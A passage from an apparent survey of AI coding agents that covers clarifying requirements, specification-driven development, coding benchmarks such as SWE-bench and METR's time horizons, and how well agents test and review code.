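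Besides asking good questions, agents have to turn the answers into working software. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 480 software projects to build from short, vague requests. An agent could put up to 16 questions to a simulated user, which answered from a fixed record of the missing requirements. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases, and no model got more than 13 of the 480 projects entirely right. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the missing requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer test cases.

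On a subset of 50 projects, Peng and colleagues also gave the agents all the answers at the start. Four of the six models still did worse than with a complete, organised requirements document. Newer models would probably score higher overall, but the comparison suggests that turning scattered answers into one coherent document before coding helps.

### Choosing a design

Wang and colleagues found 376 design tasks in 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. Interfaces were the most common subject (73 tasks), followed by design patterns, which are standard solutions to recurring problems (62), and the architecture of the whole system (52). A typical architecture task took 11 rounds of conversation, compared with two for a design pattern. The developers mostly wanted information or code. Unger and colleagues summarise a study by Huang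 and colleagues in which experienced developers valued agents but kept design decisions for themselves.

However, an agent can make a design decision without anybody noticing. When the agent in the rate-limiting example reused the login limiter, it also adopted whatever choices the limiter's programmer had made. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in 5,625 trials with four agents. In most trials, the agents added a feature to a small web application and had two acceptable ways to write it. For example, the tests accepted code that returned a task's ID as either a number or text.

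When there were no existing examples to copy, all four agents preferred the same option in each of six such choices. When all the existing code used the other option, they switched to it in 359 of 360 trials. This is less surprising given that the instructions told them to follow the existing conventions. The new feature dealt with tasks, and when the three existing files on tasks used one option and the three on projects used the other, the agents followed the task files about 96% of the time. In some cases, moving a single example to another file took the agents from never copying it to always copying it.

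Zhu and colleagues then tried to make agents depart from the existing code. Agents did so in 59 of 60 trials when given a written rule that explicitly took priority over that code, in 38 when given an example of the new style, and in none without guidance. In four real open-source projects, adding such a rule to the agent's instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120. An outdated design choice therefore tends to spread through new code unless somebody writes down what should replace it. Some teams, including one at OpenAI, also enforce architectural rules with automatic checks. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents a tool in which the agent asks the programmer to make design decisions, records them and links them to the code.

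These were small choices, visible in a line or two of code. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) looked at the structure of whole systems. They compared 74 open-source Java projects that had started using agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agent use at the time of matching. They took monthly snapshots of each project from six months before adoption to six months after, or over the same period for the comparison projects. A program counted "architectural smells", structural faults such as packages that depend on one another in a circle. They then compared the change in the adopting projects with the change in the others, to remove trends that affected both groups.

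The adopters' code grew by 12.8% relative to the other projects, but their number of smells rose by only 1.1%, a rise that could easily be chance. Smells per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement, because the faults were still there and the projects had only gained more code.

The result is mildly reassuring, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of smells (structural faults) runs from about –8% to +11%, so smells could have grown almost as fast as the code. Six months is also a short time for an architecture to decay. The study identified adopters by configuration files and labels on commits, so it doesn't show who made the design decisions. A count of smells also can't show whether a design suits its purpose.

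### From role-playing to written specifications

MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, were early attempts to have language models handle everything from requirements to finished code by imitating a software company. In MetaGPT, one instance of a model wrote the requirements as product manager, another wrote the design as architect, and others wrote and tested the code. ChatDev also gave models different roles and had them work through the stages of development by conversing with each other.

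Giving the models job titles divided the work but added no information about what the customer wanted. A model playing a product manager had only the user's request and its training to work from, and the next model built on its guesses. Breaux and Singhal describe the same risk in any series of AI steps that build on one another's output.

General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have largely replaced these systems. One model can now work through all the stages and check its guesses against the real codebase. Rombaut left MetaGPT out of his 2026 comparison of coding agents because he classed it as a platform for coordinating agents. MetaGPT's practice of writing requirements and a design before the code is still common, but people now use those documents to direct the agent.

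### How specification-driven development works

In specification-driven development, a written specification guides the agent's work. Tools for it include GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec. Details vary, but the usual sequence is:

1. A developer describes the intent in a few sentences.
2. The agent asks questions and drafts a specification, which covers what the software must do and the acceptance criteria, the conditions it must meet. The developer corrects and approves it.
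3. The agent drafts a plan, with the technical design and a list of tasks.
4. The agent writes the code and tests.
5. The team checks the result against the specification. If they don't match, the team either fixes the code or revises the specification.

In an ordinary chat, the developer's intent is spread over many messages and is easily lost when the session ends. The code remains, but it doesn't explain why someone wanted it, and an agent can produce more code than anyone wants to read. A specification is shorter, stays in the repository, and can guide colleagues and future agents. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, call it a contract between people and agents. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) treats the specification as the authority even when it is wrong, so the team corrects the specification first and then changes the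 code to match.

This resembles how programmers edit source code and let a compiler produce the program that runs. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules, while two agents can interpret the same English sentence differently.

The sequence is also messier in practice. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for the method, and analysed specifications from 266 active public repositories. Agents drafted most of the interviewees' specifications. Most of the interviewees who hadn't built tools read the drafts only partially or had other agents review them. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found something similar in student projects. Agents had committed every specification in six of them, and one student's whole instruction was "you can write the spec".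 Only 39% of the lines added across the projects came from commits that pointed to an existing specification.

Specifications also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification under which a user's session expires after 30 minutes. If the code sets the limit to 60 minutes, the agent may have made a mistake, or the team may have changed the limit without updating the specification. An automatic check can detect the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether to change the code or the specification. Detailed specifications probably go out of date sooner. About 78% of the specifications in the repositories included details of how to build the software, often the names of particular functions or files, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

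It isn't clear how much the method improves the software. Most of the interviewees found agents more reliable with specifications, but the models were also improving at the same time. One team that Agarwal and colleagues found on Reddit reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and that it couldn't prove the code was better. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the repositories with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. But the correlation across all repositories was weak (about –0.2), and careful teams may write both better specifications and better code.

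Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of writing a specification may come from the developer thinking the task through before handing it over. They propose an experiment with three agents. The developer would write a specification and give it to the first agent, write one for the second but withhold it, and write none for the third. If the first two did equally well, the benefit would come from the thinking rather than the document.

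### A limit per user or per account

Suppose the online shop also sells to businesses. Each business has one account, and its employees are separate users of that account. The shop's manager wants to allow each account 100 requests a minute, because the shop promised this in its contracts. The developer asks an agent to "limit each customer to 100 requests a minute".

"Customer" could mean the user or the account. The agent finds that the existing login limiter counts per user and does the same. It drafts a specification that limits each user to 100 requests a minute, and the developer skims and approves it. The agent writes the code and a test in which one user sends 101 requests and the API refuses the last one. The test passes, but a business with 40 users can now send 4,000 requests a minute.

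| Test, within one minute | If the limit is per user | If the limit is per account |
|---|---|---|
| One user sends 101 requests | API refuses 1 | API refuses 1 |
| Two users on one account send 60 requests each | API refuses none | API refuses 20 |

The first test can't reveal the mistake because it gives the same result under both interpretations. The second test can reveal it only if whoever writes the test knows which result the shop wants. Comparing the code with the specification wouldn't help, because they agree. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three.

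The agent could have avoided the mistake by asking whether users on the same account share the limit. But it would first have had to notice the ambiguity, and the login limiter made one interpretation look settled.

### Who should decide what to build?

The choice of limit also affects customers differently. A limit per account gives a business with 40 employees the same allowance as a sole trader, and one employee's faulty script can lock out the other 39. With a limit per user, a few large businesses could slow the API down for everyone else. Usage data would help the shop decide, but the shop would still have to choose whose interests come first. The need for that choice is the main argument for giving requirements a human owner, and it is stronger for software that decides who gets a loan or a hospital appointment. Practitioners surveyed by Hess and colleagues also doubted AI more for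 weighing trade-offs and building consensus than for finding gaps.

The counterargument is that people in a hurry do requirements work badly. They interview two customers instead of 50, or approve a document they haven't read. An agent can interview everyone, compare all the answers and recheck the whole specification after every change. Korn and colleagues expect their chatbot to be most useful for interviewing large numbers of stakeholders. Some practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said an agent's questions or drafts had shown them what they hadn't yet decided.

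The evidence doesn't yet establish that agents are better interviewers than hurried people. Korn and colleagues found similar numbers of errors, and they studied only simulated interviews. But agents could be useful without being better, because many of the interviews they could conduct would otherwise not happen.

The two arguments are mostly about different tasks, so a team can accept both. Agents can collect needs, point out conflicts and draft the specification, while a person resolves the important conflicts. The larger problem is that a human owner who approves specifications without reading them isn't deciding anything. Asking people to read every page seems unrealistic, since few interviewees did so. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, even if agents produce everything else. Most interviewees who set or checked these criteria,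 or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't mention verification as a problem, although a sample of 21 is too small to show that these practices prevented defects. For the rate limiter, the owner would need to approve only the two tests in the table, and that approval would also record who made the decision.

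## How well do agents write code, and what do coding benchmarks measure?

The best coding agents now pass the tests for most single, well-described tasks on the main benchmarks. They do much worse when they have to keep extending their own code. The scores are also easy to misread, because the tests can pass wrong solutions and fail correct ones.

### How SWE-bench turns an old bug into a task

SWE-bench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for SWE-agent, takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects. According to Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the benchmark's creators collected pull requests that maintainers had merged, along with the GitHub issues (bug reports or feature requests) they addressed. They kept only the pull requests that also changed the project's tests.

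For each task, the agent receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It doesn't receive the human fix, called the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. The agent writes its own patch, and a program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

- **Fail-to-Pass** tests fail on the old code because of the bug, and should pass once someone has fixed it.
- **Pass-to-Pass** tests already passed on the old code, and should still pass afterwards.

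Suppose the online shop's checkout once crashed when a customer applied a discount code to an empty basket. The Fail-to-Pass test would repeat that step, and the Pass-to-Pass tests would check that discounts on full baskets were still correct. An agent could stop the crash by switching off discounts, but its patch would then fail the Pass-to-Pass tests. A task counts as resolved only if the patch passes both sets of tests, and the agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

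This makes scoring easy and consistent, and every task was once a problem in a real project. But the tests cover only what the original developers thought to check, and the benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix changed. Brand and Denain cite research in which some passing patches introduced bugs that the rest of the test suite would have caught.

### From SWE-bench to Verified to Pro

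Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had unclear descriptions or unfair tests. For SWE-bench Verified, each task in a large sample was assessed by three people, and more than two-thirds of the sample was removed. The remaining 500 tasks became a standard measure of coding agents.

Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of these tasks were still faulty. The five leading systems at the time all failed the same 85 tasks. They examined 40 of the hardest tasks and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all the unsolved tasks were invalid, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Extending that rate to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

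Most of the tasks are small:

| Estimated time for an engineer who knows the code | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The time estimates may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had engineers attempt four tasks from the first row, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Even so, a high score on Verified is mainly evidence that an agent can make small repairs. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from one project, Django.

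The other weakness is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the benchmark's tasks or answers. All 12 repositories are public, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so a model may have seen the human fix and be able to reproduce some of it without working out the problem. Scores still depend on the harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 62.3% of the tasks with one harness and 70.2% with another.

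OpenAI eventually concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a meaningful measure and encouraged developers to switch to the newer SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks are built in much the same way but are longer and more realistic, and some come from private repositories.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro

Leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

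OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents built on Codex then investigated each one by running tests and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The real number could be higher, because both reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

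OpenAI sorted most of the problems into four categories. The examples below are based on a hypothetical benchmark task, adding rate limiting to the shop's orders API.

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests look for a function called "check_rate", a name the request never mentioned | Down, because working solutions fail |
| Underspecified request | The tests expect each refusal to include a waiting time, which nobody asked for | Down, because the agent can't know about the requirement |
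| Low-coverage tests | The tests use one customer account with one user, so they can't tell a limit per user from a limit per account | Up, because incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading request | The request says 100 requests a minute, but the tests expect 60 | Down, because an agent that follows the request fails |

Three of these faults should lower scores, which makes 80.3% surprisingly high. The engineers chose low-coverage tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves about 25% with faults that should make a correct solution fail. If those faults always made correct solutions fail, no agent could score more than about 75%. The agent-assisted review found fewer faults, but its figures still give a maximum score of about 77%.

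Some agents must therefore have passed tasks they should have failed. An agent might guess an unstated requirement from conventions in the surrounding code, which is a useful skill. It might also have seen the merged code in training, in which case passing is weak evidence of how it would do on a new project. We can't tell from the overall score which of these happened.

Models still clearly became much better at passing these tests. The same tasks were presumably broken at the start and end of the eight months, so their faults alone can't explain a rise of 57 points. It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to private code with unpublished requirements.

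### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a fair set of tests checks only part of what a maintainer cares about. In a study METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests to their projects, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them worked on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

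METR also gave the reviewers 47 of the original human patches. Maintainers had already merged all of them, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. Some rejections of agents' work therefore probably reflect differences in taste or changes in a project's standards, so METR used the human result as its baseline.

Suppose maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks. They accepted the human patches for 68%, so the model's adjusted score is 34% divided by 68%, or 50%. The automatic scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

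After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average. Before it, the gap was about 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that roughly 57% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and 22% would have satisfied a maintainer, or about 33% after the adjustment. (METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A small check supported this, with a maintainer accepting a failing patch for only one of 27 issues.)

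Some patches were rejected for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. Others were rejected because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. These functional failures matter to everyone, including people who only want working software and care less about style.

METR also found that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

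The study doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and METR doesn't claim this. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work several times in response to maintainers' comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and the maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 repositories. They also couldn't use continuous integration, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR favoured the agents in one way, by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

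The 24-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for current agents in ordinary use, where they can respond to comments. But it shows that the percentage of benchmark issues an agent resolves can be well above the percentage of its patches that are ready to merge.

### What happens when agents build on their own code?

Every SWE-bench task starts from code that human developers wrote and maintained, and the agent never returns to its patch. Its score therefore doesn't drop if the patch solves the task but makes later changes harder.

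*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) removes this protection. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on the code's structure, automatic fixes and finally support for three more languages. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone will have to rebuild much of it later.

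At each checkpoint, the agent gets its existing code and a new specification, but not its earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's required external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design. The agent never sees the tests or their results.

GPT 5.5 did best of 15 models, but how well it did depends on which tests have to pass:

| What has to pass at a checkpoint | Checkpoints GPT 5.5 passed |
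|---|---|
| Core tests, for behaviour the specification states or shows | 66.8% |
| All the checkpoint's own tests, including unusual inputs and errors | 28.1% |
| All of these plus the tests from earlier checkpoints | 14.8% |

No model passed all the checkpoints of even one problem. The 14.8% understates the quality of the code, because one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint causes every later checkpoint to fail. The 66.8% is too lenient a measure for software that people depend on. The 28.1% is perhaps the fairest measure of how often the agent completed the latest piece of work, although even that work had to fit into code the agent had already written.

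Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. They defined verbosity as the share of lines that were duplicated or matched a list of wasteful patterns. Their other measure, structural erosion, tracks how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function and rises with each extra branch. Each function gets a "mass":

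mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 in total, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds a feature to the large function, raising its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 64%.

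Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, repeating nearly identical code for each of seven options. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub. Average erosion was 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the repositories include established projects whose developers had time to tidy up, while the agents were told only to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the repositories' average. But the share of checkpoints it fully passed fell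 from 14.8% to 9.2%, and in most cases such prompts didn't stop quality from declining over successive checkpoints.

These results look much worse than those of Larsen and Moghaddam, who found almost no increase in structural faults in real projects that adopted agents. One likely reason is that people in those projects could reject bad changes or ask for a cleaner design, while nobody did this in SlopCodeBench. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about unattended agents than about closely supervised ones.

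### Maintaining a codebase that people started

Small programs built from scratch might be a special case. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the histories of seven established open-source projects in five programming languages. It groups past commits into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development, and records which milestones depend on others. An agent works through a project's milestones while keeping its earlier changes, including mistakes.

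Deng and colleagues report that leading models score over 80% on isolated tasks, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The continuous-work score combines how much of the new functionality works with how well the agent avoids breaking what already worked. On the stricter measure of fully completed milestones, the best result was 13.37%, from Gemini 3 Pro.

Agents added working features at a steady pace throughout a project, but they increasingly failed to keep old features working. Early bugs spread to later milestones that depended on the faulty code, and errors eventually built up faster than agents could fix them. Agents did better when they explored the codebase before changing it and tested their work.

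In SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench, agents have to build on their own earlier code, including its errors, which adds to the difficulty of long tasks. *SWE-EVO* (2025) also uses large tasks, in which agents make the changes described in a project's release notes. But each task starts from the project's own code, so an agent doesn't inherit its previous errors. The other two benchmarks are therefore closer to the job of maintaining software.

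Single-issue scores are more useful to a team that wants an agent to fix individual bugs, especially if a person will review every patch. A team that plans to leave an agent in charge of a codebase for weeks should give more weight to long-run scores. The results reported here for the two long-run benchmarks don't include the newest models, which would probably do better. GPT-6.1 Sol's large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in rebuilding the atlas database tool suggest that agents are quickly getting better at long tasks too.

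### How long a task can an agent complete?

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure based on human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

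The gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. Its odds are 1 to 1 at two hours and 2 to 1 at one hour. At 30 minutes they are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of success, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people it times are new to them, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours on their first day than to what an experienced employee could do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always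 succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The 2025 paper estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 by early 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low.

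The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The models had begun to succeed at nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving few long ones that could distinguish between them. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

The general trend in METR's time horizons seems solid, but a statement such as "this model has a 12-hour horizon" needs a wide margin of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult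 for AI. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Results from late 2026

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

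AI companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's November figures were more mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), so a single average would hide the difference between these kinds of technical work.

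Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data undermine the most dramatic forecasts. He compared OpenAI's internal results with an estimate of the leading models' results on METR's measure, extrapolated from their scores on a general capability index. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. When Naam used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratio was 33.

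The 12-minute figure and agents' completion of nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks can both be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If an agent succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, and its odds of success fall by a third each time the length doubles, it would still succeed at about 45% of three-hour tasks. Real work may produce this pattern because even a short task can fail for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a missing password or an unclear request.

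Naam is therefore right that a time horizon from clean benchmark tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work reliably inside a company. His ratios are less informative, because they compare an extrapolation with results on a different set of tasks. The demanding 80% threshold also makes the difference look larger. The ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

Other tests on real work also show more modest results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The tasks covered the organisation's general work, so they don't measure coding alone. But for someone deciding whether to hand over a whole job, they usefully complement benchmarks whose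 tasks all come with a clear description and hidden tests.

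## Can agents test and review their own work?

The benchmarks in the previous section scored agents with tests that somebody else wrote. In ordinary work, an agent usually writes the tests for its own code, and another agent often reviews the result. Agents now find many faults that human reviewers miss. But when an agent misunderstands a request, its tests may reflect the same misunderstanding, and its reviewer may share it.

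### What agents test, and against what standard

A test needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which testers call an oracle. Where the oracle comes from depends on the kind of testing the agent does.

| Kind of testing | What the agent does | What reveals a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Calls one small piece of code with chosen inputs | The result differs from one that the agent or a person wrote down |
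| Reproducing a bug | Writes a test that fails in the way a user described | The program behaves as the bug report says |
| Driving the interface | Opens the application in a browser and clicks through it as a customer would | The screen doesn't show what the request calls for |
| Fuzzing | Feeds the program large numbers of random inputs | The program crashes |
| Security audit | Searches the code for weaknesses and tries to exploit them | The attack works |

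Fuzzing looks for crashes, which are faults whatever the online shop asked for, so it depends little on whether the agent understood the request. Setting up fuzzing for a particular program used to take a specialist. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an OpenAI security model setting it up for zlib, a compression library. SecurityWeek reports that the same model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing known vulnerabilities.

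Unit tests are much more exposed to misunderstanding, because the agent often writes both the code and the expected result.

### The tests agents write in real projects

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 18,375 merged pull requests in which agents took part with 95,759 that showed no trace of an agent. The pull requests came from 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. About 60% of each group changed test code. Because projects that use agents heavily may also have different testing habits, the researchers then compared pull requests within the same repository and adjusted for size. In this comparison, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. If 60% of a project's other pull requests changed tests, about 71% of those involving agents would.

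Agents also added tests more often than people did, but modified and deleted existing tests less often. Adding a test is fairly self-contained, whereas changing one requires knowing why somebody wrote it. Milanese and colleagues cite a related benchmark study by Shang and colleagues, in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but did not check the program's new behaviour. Unlike a failing test, an outdated test that passes gives the agent no error message.

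Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. In the 95 repositories that Milanese and colleagues could build, they found no difference between the groups in how well tests covered the changed code. They also cite a less favourable study of 4,882 agent pull requests by Dipongkor and colleagues. Among the pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python cases. Existing tests already covered 61.5% of the new Java lines, which partly explains the low Java figure, but only 27% of the new Python lines.

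Even high coverage wouldn't show that the code is correct, because coverage only measures which lines ran. The test that sends 101 requests from one user can run every line of the rate limiter without checking whether the limit applies to the whole account, as it should. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests at about the same rate with or without tests. The pull requests with tests were larger, though, which may have offset any advantage from including them.

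### How a reviewing agent reads a change

The harness gives the reviewing agent a copy of the repository, the diff, and the title and description of the pull request. The agent reads the diff and then searches for other code that the change affects. In the rate-limiting example, a good reviewer would look up how the shop runs its orders API and notice that each of the four servers would keep a separate count. The agent then lists its findings, usually with the most serious first.

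Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded how ten models reviewed code. The agents spent most of their steps reading and searching, and they rarely ran the code. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Opus 5's reviews were also longer, with a median of about 35 steps compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some teams divide code review among several agents. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) used four agents to review code and a fifth to fix the problems they found. On 465 agent-written pull requests, the agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point of code quality on a ten-point scale. Agents took more steps to review poor code but didn't write more comments about it. The difference may come from file size, since poor code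 tended to be in larger files.

### How many faults do reviewing agents find?

In a "lights-off" software factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. To see how close agents are to this, Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of the pull requests, a human reviewer had spotted the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug was found only after the merge, and the researchers traced the fix back to the pull request that had introduced it.

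The agents weren't told that there was a bug to find. Three models then voted on whether any of an agent's top five findings described the bug.

| Reviewing model | Found, of bugs that people caught before the merge | Found, of bugs that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
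| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% five months earlier. Yang and colleagues compare Opus 5's score with 50% for people alone and 82.1% for people and Opus 5 together. The researchers chose half of the tasks from bugs that people had caught, so the 50% doesn't really measure human skill. Opus 5's score on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, nearly two-thirds, is more informative. None of these scores accounts for bugs that remain undiscovered.

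The agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from two large private codebases than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source code. This difference explained about a fifth of the gap. Contamination might explain some of the rest, even though the researchers removed each repository's later history. Agents also missed more bugs in large changes and in pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. Some relied on a misleading description or code comment without checking it.

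*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested eight reviewing agents and a commercial one, and reports a lower figure. The strongest found only about a third of the known defects. Yang and colleagues describe the original CR-Bench as tracing SWE-bench fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs. If the new version does the same, all of its bugs got past reviewers, so its result should be compared with the last column of the table, where results range from 23% to 64% depending on the model. The two benchmarks therefore don't necessarily conflict.

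### False alarms and unused suggestions

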